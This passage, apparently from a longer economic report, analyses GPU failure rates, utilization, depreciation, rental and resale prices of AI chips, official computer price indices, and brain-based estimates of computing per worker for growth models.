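Dividing failures by total years of service avoids this error. Titan's GPUs accumulated over 100,000 GPU-years, so 4,220 failures come to about 0.04 per GPU-year. If the older GPUs accounted for only half of those years, their rate was about 0.08. More than 30,000 GPUs served in Titan's 18,688 positions, which implies over 11,000 replacements, or about 0.11 per GPU-year. Because replacements outnumbered failures, operators must have removed many GPUs that had not yet failed.

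Using an annual depreciation rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3 can double the growth rate. Suppose a data center's net output is worth half its purchase price each year and its owners reinvest everything. The stock then doubles in 3.5 years if depreciation is 0.3, and in 1.7 years if it is 0.1.

There is little data on how modern AI chips wear after their fifth year. The training logs cover weeks or months, Delta's log covers 2.3 years, and no B200 is close to five years old. Léobet and colleagues report that GPUs at Jean Zay do intensive computing for five to six years, then lighter work for several more. This shows that long service is possible, but the evidence comes from earlier chips.

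Failures late in a GPU's life matter little when the stock of GPUs grows fast, as with Whelan's lightbulbs. If the stock doubled every year, only about 3 percent of it would be more than five years old, compared with half if it doubled every five years.

### Three kinds of utilization

Utilization can mean the share of hours in which customers rent or book a machine. On Jean Zay's H100s, that share is about 88 percent. But a booked GPU may still sit idle. Monitoring software on Delta showed average utilization of 51 percent for A100s and 20 percent for recently arrived H100s. Lablup cites a median of about 52 percent in Microsoft's clusters.

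Epoch's 71 percent is a share of power capacity, which can differ from the share of time chips are busy because idle chips still use electricity. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) measured an H100 rated at 700 watts, which drew 72 watts with nothing loaded and 122 watts with a model loaded and waiting for requests. If busy chips drew their full rating and idle ones drew 122 watts, an average draw of 71 percent would mean the chips were busy 65 percent of the time.

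The third kind is the share of peak arithmetic that a busy chip achieves. ByteDance reached 55 percent when training on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). In *the yield rate of large training clusters*, the company Ceramic AI considers 40 percent typical, but puts the figure at 20 percent for mixture-of-experts models trained in the FP8 format. These models use only part of their network for each word, so they need fewer operations, and a low share isn't necessarily waste.

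Effective output is the share of hours in use, times the share of that time spent making progress, times the share of peak arithmetic achieved. Multiplying by the share of power drawn as well would count idle hours twice, because that share already reflects them.

The table starts from Epoch's capital cost of $19,000 per petaFLOP/s at peak FP8 speed. It uses 96 percent effective time, the middle of the range for the later Meta job, and the 43 percent arithmetic share that Patel and Nishball measured on H100s.

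| Case | Hours in use | Effective time | Peak arithmetic | Effective share of capacity | Capital cost per effective petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy cluster, conventional model | 88% | 96% | 43% | 36% | $52,000 |
| Busy cluster, mixture-of-experts model | 88% | 96% | 20% | 17% | $112,000 |
| Half-idle cluster, mixture-of-experts model | 52% | 96% | 20% | 10% | $190,000 |

If each worker-equivalent needs 0.23 petaFLOP/s of continuous computing, its capital cost is about $12,000, $26,000 and $44,000 in the three cases, compared with about $4,300 at peak speed. Idle hours and unused arithmetic capacity account for nearly all of the difference, and failures account for little.

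Idle hours mostly reflect a lack of demand. If an AI worker costing a few dollars an hour could replace a person earning $30 an hour, owners would have a strong reason to keep every chip busy. The half-idle case is therefore a poor guide to an economy short of workers, and the two busy cases give a more relevant range of $12,000 to $26,000 per worker. Higher demand alone wouldn't raise the arithmetic share, which depends on chip design and software.

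## Market prices and company accounts of how AI chips earn and lose value

GPUs seldom fail permanently in their first few years, but customers might stop paying for them long before they fail. Since 2025, investors, chip makers and cloud companies have argued publicly about how soon customers will stop. Rental and resale prices offer a way to test their claims. Rents also show how much a dollar of computing equipment earns in a year, which is the output figure in the growth rule.

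### Useful lives in company accounts

Around 2020, the largest cloud companies depreciated their servers over three or four years. Amazon was the first to lengthen the period, according to theCUBE Research, and its rivals soon followed.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Five to six years in January 2024; back to five for some servers in January 2025 |
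| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Four to six years in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | about 6 years | Six years by 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Lengthened to 5.5 years in 2025 |

Microsoft attributed its longer period to better technology and to software that let it run servers more efficiently, according to filing text quoted by Hudson Labs. It kept the same range for servers through its 2026 fiscal year, but in July 2026 it lengthened the useful life of its data center and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, CFO Dive reports. Making the same change in Epoch AI's model would cut the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt facility by only about $0.3 billion, or 3 percent.

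In 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some of its computing equipment, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own assumption. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) cites Amazon's accounts, in which the change added $889 million of depreciation over nine months and reduced net income by $677 million. Amazon's decision to retire some equipment early also added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to Usvyatsky's newsletter, Deep Quarry.

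These figures are weak evidence about GPUs. Under US accounting rules, the life of equipment depends on how long the company expects to use it, so two companies can properly choose different lives for the same chip. Usvyatsky also points out that companies chose the longer lives for whole fleets of servers, many of which then held mostly ordinary processors. The same policy continued to apply as GPUs became a larger share of the equipment. She rejects the charge of fraud but expects companies that use six years for GPUs to follow Amazon.

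### The case for two or three years

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips have an economic life of only two or three years because Nvidia releases better ones so often. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Depreciating $60 billion of servers over six years instead of three lowers the annual charge from $20 billion to $10 billion. The total charge is the same, so the longer life raises early profits and lowers later ones.

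Nvidia said its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they have seen the chips last that long, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). The company also pointed to a second-hand market. A chip that no longer suits the training of leading models can still do scientific computing or inference, which means running finished models for users.

In *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy doubts that the market for older chips is large enough. He argues that Nvidia sells over $115 billion of data center equipment a year, far more than buyers of older chips could absorb, and that each new generation arrives before those buyers have absorbed the last. He notes that H100 rental prices had fallen about 70 percent from a peak of over $8 an hour. By December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour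 and an A100 for $1.35, which he takes to be little more than running costs.

The claim about running costs looks wrong. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, estimates that keeping an A100 in service costs about $0.40 an hour in cash, nearly all of it for data center space. The chip brought in $1.35 an hour, more than three times that cost.

Kshirsagar's argument about electricity is stronger. In a data center with no spare power, an old chip uses power that a newer one could use more profitably. In late November 2026, an Nvidia B200 rented for 3.2 times as much as an H100 but used far less than 3.2 times as much power. An owner short of power could therefore raise revenue by replacing H100s that still earned several times their running costs.

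Brightman (2026), in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, also arrives at about three years. Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, calculated the yearly profit on an H100 from its hourly rent, assuming customers rent it 60 percent of the time. From the revenue he subtracted running costs, a fifth of the purchase price for depreciation, and an 8 percent return on the chip's remaining book value. By this calculation, the chip made $36,000 in its second year and lost $4,400 in its fourth, according to *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026).

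Those results depend on unusually high early rents and unusually low late ones. At 60 percent utilization, each dollar of hourly rent brings in $5,256 a year. Making a $36,000 profit in a year would therefore require an hourly rent above $6.85, even before subtracting costs. SemiAnalysis' quarterly index of H100 rents has not been that high since it began in the second half of 2023. For early 2026, Brightman used a rent below $1, which he attributes in his notes to the open spot market. One-year contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. If he used a $1 rent for the fourth year, replacing it with the contract rent would turn the $4,400 loss into a profit of about $2,700.

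Cloud companies have kept chips for much longer than three years. Zeoli lists Nvidia's K80, which Google and Microsoft retired after about seven years, the V100, which Microsoft retired after eight, and the P100, which Google retired after nine. None was retired because it had stopped working. On the Delta supercomputer, operators physically replaced fewer than 1 percent of GPUs a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defends a useful life of five to six years. Such long service suggests that chips still have value after three years, though it doesn't prove that their last years were profitable.

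Burry and Brightman are describing how quickly AI chips become obsolete, not how quickly they lose working capacity, so a growth model with fixed technology shouldn't use a three-year life even if that estimate is correct. Brightman makes a similar distinction. Assuming a three-year life, he estimates that only about $215 billion of the $650 billion that big cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 adds to the value of their capital, while their computing capacity grows much faster.

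### What happened to rents

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* provides the most detailed public history of H100 rents. The index combines prices from cloud companies and GPU marketplaces with survey data. Its contract figures cover the middle half of the prices survey participants reported.

| Period | Composite index, per GPU-hour | One-year contracts, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
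| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

Most rentals by value are on contract, so contract prices are a better guide to what owners earn. They never approached the $8 peak. From late 2023 to October 2025, just before Burry made his case, their midpoint fell from about $2.98 to $1.70, or 24 percent a year. By April 2026 it had recovered to $2.40, so the average decline since late 2023 was about 8 percent a year, a third of the rate measured six months earlier.

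The recovery came from a shortage, which SemiAnalysis attributes to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). Some operators also delayed new data centers because server prices had jumped. AI companies kept renewing their contracts for H100 clusters, so those chips never returned to the market, and some renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Even in November 2025, near the low point, the cloud company CoreWeave reported H100 renewals at only 5 percent below the original price, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*.

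Rents stayed high through the autumn. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives November 28 prices of $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200 and $9.52 for a B200. The B200 price is about 2.6 times the $3.68 that SemiAnalysis reported in April, but the two figures may come from different methods, so the size of the rise is approximate.

Advertised prices can be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

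Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, compares GPU rents with a straight line that falls to zero over six years. By October 2026, every GPU model in his data rented for 9 to 143 percent more than the line implied. But the A100 and H100 had spent more time below the line than above it, and the surplus dates mostly from April. Both findings weaken the newsletter's own case, although its publisher, a16z, invests in AI companies.

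The shortage makes it hard to say how the dispute would have ended in a normal market. Burry expected newer chips to make older ones unattractive, and rents did fall quickly for two years. They stopped falling because demand outgrew the supply of both old and new chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a more lasting reason for demand, which is that running open-weight models on older GPUs is a cheap alternative to paying for closed ones.

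### Why resale prices fall faster than rents

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked eBay prices for used GPUs. By March 2026, a V100 that cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 sold for $60, a loss of 99.4 percent. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory had fallen from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900, a loss of 84 percent, or about 27 percent a year. Zeoli finds that the cost of renting an A100 fell more slowly, by about 18 percent a year, from $4.10 an hour in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 in 2026.

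Part of the difference arises because a chip, like Whelan's lightbulb, has fewer years of earnings left as it ages. Suppose an H100 earns $12,000 a year after running costs. At 9.5 percent interest, it is worth about $53,000 with six years of service left and $21,000 with two, a 60 percent loss even if rent stays the same. If buyers also expect the shortage to end and rent to halve in the chip's last year, its price with two years left drops to $16,000.

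The rest of the difference probably comes from the resale market itself. At the 2026 rents, an A100 rented out 70 percent of the time earns $3,800 to $7,200 a year after running costs, so a buyer who paid $1,900 would recover the money in three to six months. Buyers would bid up the price if anyone could use a card on its own, but a card needs a compatible server, power, cooling and a network, and data centers were full.

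Installed AI chips seldom come up for sale. Owners rarely move a rack after installing it, and the loan terms of CoreWeave and two other cloud companies forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Estimates of resale value conflict because there are so few comparable sales. Cao and colleagues elsewhere list a used A100 at $5,800, three times the eBay figure. National Law Review cites reports of three-year-old H100s selling for less than half the price of new ones, while Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80 percent of its original value. Rents are therefore a better basis for modeling a chip's income than resale prices, which are a rough guide at best.

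Even the $60 chips can do useful work. Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 used V100s and ran language models on it for a year. Building the same cluster in March 2026 would have cost $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s. The old chips used much more electricity per word produced, so the cluster made economic sense only where power was cheap. Nvidia also dropped the V100 from new versions of its CUDA software in August 2025, which makes the chip less valuable to anyone who wants to run current programs.

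### Output per dollar of computing equipment

An eight-GPU server costs $425,000 with its share of the data center. If the GPUs rent for $2.50 an hour and customers take 80 percent of the hours, the yearly income is:

8 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 0.80 × $2.50 = $140,160

The server earns 33 cents a year per dollar of capital. Subtracting 2.4 cents for running costs, as in Epoch AI's model, leaves about 31 cents, so the server earns back its price in a little over three years. If all of that income were reinvested and servers depreciated by 10 percent a year, the stock of servers would double in 3.4 years. If a modeler instead entered Burry's three-year life as 33 percent depreciation, the stock would shrink.

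Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a much shorter payback time of about one year. They put the cost of a GB200 rack at $4.5 million and its running costs at $190,000 a year. Rental prices on three cloud companies' websites in October 2025 ranged from $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. These figures alone imply a payback time of five to eight months. The one-year estimate allows for idle hours, failed chips, discounts on long contracts and the cost of the software that manages rentals, none of which they could measure.

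Even the lowest of the three website prices gives 4.5 times as much income per dollar of capital as the eight-GPU example. Nearly all of the gap comes from the rent, which is $10.50 per GPU-hour for the rack and $2.50 in the example. The rack is a newer and faster model, and its rent is an advertised rate for customers who make no commitment. Counting every hour as rented adds another 25 percent, but the rack's higher cost per GPU offsets most of that.

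The table applies both capital costs to a range of rents. The B200 rows use the cost of a GB200 rack, which contains chips of the same generation.

| Basis | Rent per GPU-hour | Hours rented | Net output per dollar of capital | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 80% | $0.20 | 5.0 years |
| H100, example above | $2.50 | 80% | $0.31 | 3.3 years |
| H100, late November 2026 | $2.95 | 80% | $0.37 | 2.7 years |
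| B200, April 2026 | $3.68 | 80% | $0.37 | 2.7 years |
| B200, late November 2026 | $9.52 | 80% | $1.03 | 1.0 year |
| GB200, lowest advertised price, October 2025 | $10.50 | 100% | $1.43 | 0.7 years |

By November 2026, the shortage had made a one-year payback plausible for new chips, provided owners could rent them out at $9.52. Someone buying at that time would earn a somewhat lower return because server prices had also risen. A 25 percent increase in the rack price would reduce the return from $1.03 to about $0.88.

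Two other sources suggest that typical returns are much lower. SemiAnalysis reports that cloud companies with four- or five-year contracts usually earn a yearly return in the teens, in percent, on the whole project. A 15 percent yearly return over five years requires about 30 cents of net income a year per dollar of capital if the equipment is worth nothing at the end, according to the capital recovery formula.

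The second source is an estimate by the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, cited by Blockworks, that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. If companies depreciate their equipment over about 5.5 years, they own roughly $460 billion of it, and it earns about 22 cents a year per dollar of equipment before running costs. For a growth estimate, 20 to 40 cents is therefore better supported than the dollar or more that the highest rents imply.

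A net income of about 30 cents per dollar is also roughly what the user cost formula gives for an ordinary investment. An owner who needs 9.5 percent interest and expects the chip to lose 20 percent of its value a year must earn 29.5 cents to break even. If technology stopped improving, the chip would lose value more slowly, and competition would push rents down until they covered only the owner's costs. Today's rents therefore already include an allowance for obsolescence, so a modeler who combines them with a low depreciation rate will overstate growth somewhat.

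Chips also earn most of their money early. Zeoli calculates the earnings of an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, a figure that includes its share of the server, network and storage but not the building. With customers renting it 70 percent of the time, the chip earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At a rental price of $2.35 an hour, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years. Annual net output per dollar of the original cost therefore falls from 81 cents to 30 cents over the six years, although the chip does the same work each year. Average output per dollar measured on a young fleet would be too high for an older one.

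Rents are far below what the equipment would earn if it could fully replace workers. An H100's peak in the FP8 format is about 2 petaFLOP/s without skipping zeros. A busy cluster effectively uses 36 percent of its capacity, so the chip delivers about 0.7 petaFLOP/s, enough to replace about three workers if each requires 0.23 petaFLOP/s. If each worker did $60,000 of work a year, the chip would produce about $185,000, more than ten times its annual rent of $17,500. Current AI models can't do most of that work, competition passes some of the value on to users, and 0.23 petaFLOP/s may be too little computing to replace one worker. Rents don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap, so they measure what computing capacity earns now and give only a lower bound on what it could earn under full automation.

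When a shortage doubles the rent on an existing chip, the chip does no more work than before, and the owner gains only what the renter loses. In April 2026, Brightman reported that computing costs were a major drag on AI companies' profit margins and that leading AI companies projected operating losses of billions of dollars. Brightman adds that AI users pay less than the full cost of the computing they consume, and that AI and cloud companies absorb the difference. To that extent, rents overstate the value customers currently place on the work.

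## Quality-adjusted prices and depreciation of computers in national accounts

Rental prices for AI chips go back only a few years, and a shortage distorted the latest ones, but official US statistics on computer prices and depreciation cover decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects many of the prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, uses them to estimate how much equipment businesses own and how fast it loses value. Modelers who use these figures need to know how statisticians treat quality and obsolescence.

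### Pricing a computer that keeps improving

If a manufacturer replaces its $1,000 computer with a faster one at the same price, a quality-adjusted price index should fall because buyers get more for their money. One way to measure the fall is with a matched-model index, which compares prices only for models on sale in both periods. This works if sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive, but if they leave old prices unchanged, the index stays flat even though quality has improved.

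A hedonic price index instead estimates how much buyers pay for each feature. A statistician collects prices for many models and fits an equation such as:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + d × (year 2) + error

ln is the natural logarithm, and "year 2" equals 1 for prices from the second year and 0 for prices from the first. The coefficients b and c measure how price rises with speed and memory, and d measures the price change that speed and memory don't explain, which is the change at constant quality.

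In this invented example, models A, B and C go on sale in year 1 and model D in year 2.

| Model | Speed score | Memory | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 GB | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | 20 | 16 GB | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| C | 10 | 64 GB | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| D | 20 | 64 GB | – | $2,800 |

The matched-model index does not change, because A, B and C cost the same in both years. Suppose the statistician uses only each model's launch price for the hedonic index. B is twice as fast as A and costs twice as much, so b is 1. C has four times A's memory and costs twice as much, so c is 0.5. A computer with D's speed and memory would therefore have cost $4,000 in year 1. D costs $2,800, so d is ln(0.7), or −0.357, and the hedonic index falls by 30 percent.

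If the statistician adds the unchanged year-2 prices of A, B and C to the regression, the measured price fall shrinks from 30 percent to about 4 percent, even though those models are now poor value and may hardly sell.

### Why official prices slowed after 2010

Processor prices fell by nearly 30 percent a year on average between 1986 and 2014, but the decline in the official price index almost stopped near the end of that period. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that the slowdown came largely from the matched-model method used in the producer price index (PPI), the BLS measure of what US producers charge.

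Intel dominated the market for desktop processors. Within a year of launch, it cut the list price of every model introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have stopped cutting prices, or it may have given large customers discounts that didn't appear in its list prices. In either case, a matched-model index would miss the gains from newer chips.

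Byrne and colleagues ran hedonic regressions on 177 Intel desktop processors. Their preferred version measures quality by scores on SPEC, a standard set of computing tests, and uses only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. The table compares this version with other methods.

| Method | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI, matched models | −48% a year | −26% a year | −6% a year |
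| Hedonic, test scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, test scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Byrne and colleagues applied the PPI's method to the chips in their own sample and found that prices fell by 5 percent a year in the last period, close to the official 6 percent. The gap between their own index and the PPI therefore comes from the method, not their choice of chips.

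The technical features in the last row include clock speed, which stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat. Intel kept improving performance in other ways, such as putting several processor cores on one chip. A regression on technical features missed much of this improvement.

The evidence that the PPI was wrong is stronger than the evidence that prices fell by exactly 42 percent a year on average. They fell by 64 percent between 2010 and 2011, and by an average of 32 percent a year in the other three years. A simpler calculation also gives a lower figure, with the price per unit of performance falling by about 31 percent a year. It combines an 11 percent annual fall in the average list price of newly launched chips from 2000 to 2013 with an annual rise in performance of about 29 percent after 2004.

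For a growth model that measures computing in operations per second, 31 percent is probably the better guide. The regressions imply that, in most years after 2007, a chip twice as fast as another cost about six times as much. The hedonic index therefore counts the faster chip as equal to about six slower ones, while in a model that counts operations it equals two.

Part of the slowdown was real. Processor performance had risen by 60 percent a year in the 1990s, twice the later rate. Intel's chief executive also acknowledged around 2015 that each new generation of chips was taking about two and a half years instead of two.

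Official prices for whole computers also began to fall more slowly. BEA's index for personal computers fell by 21.5 percent a year from 1985 to 2002, but by the 2010s the official index for computing equipment was falling slowly by historical standards. Byrne and colleagues suspected measurement problems in that index too but had not yet tested the idea, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*.

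### AI servers and GPUs in the official figures

Official computer prices have recently risen. BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026) for computers and peripheral equipment was 107.8 in the first quarter of 2026 (2017 = 100), up 5 percent from a year earlier. Two-thirds of that increase came in the final quarter, when memory prices were soaring. BEA's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)* (2026) shows a similar change, with prices falling at an annual rate of 2.4 percent in late 2025 and rising at a rate of 13.9 percent in early 2026.

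If the index measured AI hardware prices well, computing of a given quality would cost 8 percent more than in 2017. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' finding that a GB200 rack produces text at a seventh to a twentieth of the H100's cost. The index also covers ordinary computers and peripherals, so it doesn't show the price of AI servers separately.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI investment, according to a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen quoted in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Carpinelli and colleagues therefore track AI hardware through the broad computer category. Purchases in that category grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025.

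Federal Reserve staff also use outside data. They take GPU data from Epoch AI and track memory costs through Korean export prices, because Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM (Federal Reserve, July 2026). Software prices are also hard to measure. Changes in how software companies charge have made matched-model comparisons harder, and the consumer price index for software has no explicit quality adjustment (Federal Reserve, May 2026).

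A hedonic index for GPUs would need a good measure of performance, as the index for processors did. Arithmetic speed is too narrow, and the cost of producing text would also reflect improvements in software. Recording AI hardware in current dollars and petaFLOP/s, as in the engineering models, is safer for a growth estimate than relying on official figures for price-adjusted computer investment.

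### How BEA sets depreciation rates

For most assets, BEA calculates depreciation from a service life and a declining-balance rate, which sets how quickly the asset loses value early in its life:

yearly depreciation rate = declining-balance rate ÷ service life

General industrial machinery outside manufacturing has a service life of 16 years and a declining-balance rate of 1.715, which gives an annual depreciation rate of 10.7 percent. BEA applies this percentage to the value that remains each year, so a $100,000 machine loses about $10,700 in its first year and $9,600 in its second.

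The declining-balance rates come mainly from work Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff published around 1980. They had good resale data for trucks, tractors, metalworking machinery and some buildings. For assets without such data, they used averages of 1.65 for equipment and 0.91 for structures. Most equipment service lives come from US Treasury studies done between the 1970s and the 1990s.

The table gives a selection of BEA's rates as of about 2012.

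| Asset | Service life | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| General industrial machinery, by industry | 12–27 years | 6–14% |
| Metalworking machinery, by industry | 12–27 years | 7–16% |
| Electrical transmission and distribution equipment | 33 years | 5% |
| Factories | 31 years | 3.1% |
| Office buildings | 36 years | 2.5% |
| Prepackaged software | 3 years | 55% |

The rates for buildings may be too low. Statistics Canada, using more recent sales, estimates 6 to 8 percent a year for many types of building. Its data include improvements such as new roofs and heating systems, which the Hulten and Wykoff studies left out.

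BEA's depreciation covers wear, obsolescence, accidental damage and ageing, according to *Accounting for Obsolescence*. Obsolescence can matter a lot, since BEA depreciates prepackaged software by 55 percent a year even though a copy of a program doesn't wear out. BEA had no resale data for software and chose the service life by judgment.

### Ageing and obsolescence in computers

BEA depreciates computers using schedules of value by age, derived from used prices, rather than a single rate. In an older set, *Depreciation Schedules for Autos, Computers, and Computer Peripherals*, a personal computer keeps 53 percent of its value after five years. In December 2003, BEA adopted new estimates from *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, by Dunn, Doms, Oliner and Sichel. At their average depreciation rate of 34.6 percent a year, a personal computer keeps 12 percent of its value after five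 years.

The four economists collected nearly 13,000 dealer prices for used PCs from 1985 to 2002. They ran a hedonic regression with one extra variable, the time since each model first went on sale. Prices for PCs of the same quality and age fell 32.7 percent a year. To measure the effect of ageing, they compared prices in the same year for models of different ages with the same speed and memory.

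Dealer prices cover only PCs that are still in use. Multiplying the price at each age by the share of PCs still in service accounts for retired PCs and gives an ageing rate of 22.4 percent a year. Combined with the 32.7 percent annual fall in prices, this means that a PC lost about 48 percent of its value each year (1 − 0.776 × 0.673).

More than half of the ageing rate comes from an assumption about retirement. The economists had little evidence on when owners discard PCs, so they assumed a retirement curve with an average life of five years. Under that curve, 46 percent of PCs remain in service after five years, which accounts for a loss of 14.5 percent a year. PCs still in use lost about 9 percent a year beyond the fall in computer prices.

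The economists believe even the ageing rate mostly reflects obsolescence, such as the lack of a CD-ROM drive, so 22.4 percent far overstates physical wear.

BEA's depreciation rate of 34.6 percent is higher because its price index for PCs fell by only 21.5 percent a year. Used prices reliably measure the total loss of value, so a smaller fall in computer prices leaves more of that loss to attribute to ageing. A depreciation rate and a price index should therefore come from the same source. Combining BEA's 34.6 percent with the 32.7 percent price fall would imply that a PC loses 56 percent of its value a year instead of 48 percent.

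### Obsolescence in a model with fixed technology

Suppose a computer's yearly net output is 40 percent of its purchase price, and owners spend all of it on more computers of the same kind. The table applies the one-capital growth rule with four depreciation rates. The lowest rate is close to the rate at which operators replaced GPUs on the Titan supercomputer.

| Depreciation rate | What it measures | Doubling time |
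|---|---|---|
| 10% | Approximate GPU replacement on Titan | 2.3 years |
| 22.4% | PC ageing, with hedonic prices | 3.9 years |
| 34.6% | PC ageing, with BEA's prices | 12.8 years |
| 48% | A PC's full yearly loss of value | never; the stock shrinks |

The computers do the same work in every row, so nothing physical explains why rapid growth becomes slow growth or decline at the two highest rates.

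The error is much smaller for industrial machinery because BEA's depreciation rates for it are lower. If half of the 10.7 percent rate were obsolescence, removing that half would shorten the doubling time from 2.4 years to 2.0 at the same net output.

### Counting falling prices twice

A model in which computers keep getting cheaper has the opposite problem, because it already includes the cause of obsolescence. Suppose a new computer always costs $1,000, the price of a given quality falls by 25 percent a year, and ageing takes another 20 percent of a computer's value each year. A computer bought last year is now worth $1,000 × 0.75 × 0.80 = $600, a loss of 40 percent.

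To value that computer at today's prices, a statistician starts with the $750 that a new one of the same quality now costs and subtracts 20 percent for ageing, which gives the correct value of $600. Subtracting the full 40 percent gives $450, which counts the fall in prices twice. For a computer bought three years ago, the correct value is $216 and the mistaken one is $91. BEA avoids this double counting by recording price falls in a separate revaluation account.

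A growth model that tracks petaFLOP/s makes the same mistake if it assumes each dollar buys more capacity every year and also removes old capacity as fast as its resale value falls. It should remove capacity at the rate chips fail or owners retire them.

The same error can occur in calculating the user cost of capital, because the formula has separate terms for depreciation and price changes. At 5 percent interest, a $1,000 PC that loses 48 percent of its value in a year costs its owner about $530 that year. Entering the full 48 percent as depreciation and then adding the 32.7 percent price fall would give nearly $860.

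Counting improvements in computers twice can make growth estimates too high. Official investment figures adjusted for price changes already count a faster computer as more capital. If quality-adjusted prices fall by 30 percent a year, a fixed budget buys 43 percent more capital each year. A modeler who also raises the output of each unit of capital by 43 percent a year, to account for faster chips, would calculate that the output from that budget roughly doubles every year.

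## Brain-based and task-based estimates of computing per worker

Hardware prices and rents give the cost of a petaFLOP/s. To convert that into the cost of computing that does one worker's job, a modeler also needs to know how many operations per second the job requires. Nobody can measure this directly, because no AI system can yet do everything that people do. Researchers therefore estimate it either from the computing needed to match the human brain or from the computing AI systems use on tasks that take people a known time.

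### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing

The usual source for growth studies is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can.

He gives most weight to counting the brain's mechanisms. Brain cells called neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, through connections called synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary, gives the numbers behind this calculation:

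10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough for a simple model of how a spike affects the receiving neuron, and the factor of 100 allows for more complicated effects. Modeling when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, so the total is again between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add little.

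The second method starts from a part of the brain whose function a computer can roughly reproduce, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second could do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The whole brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But Moravec assumed the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

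Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, so classifying images at that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is too low, because the visual cortex does much more than classify images, and nobody knows how much computing its other functions require.

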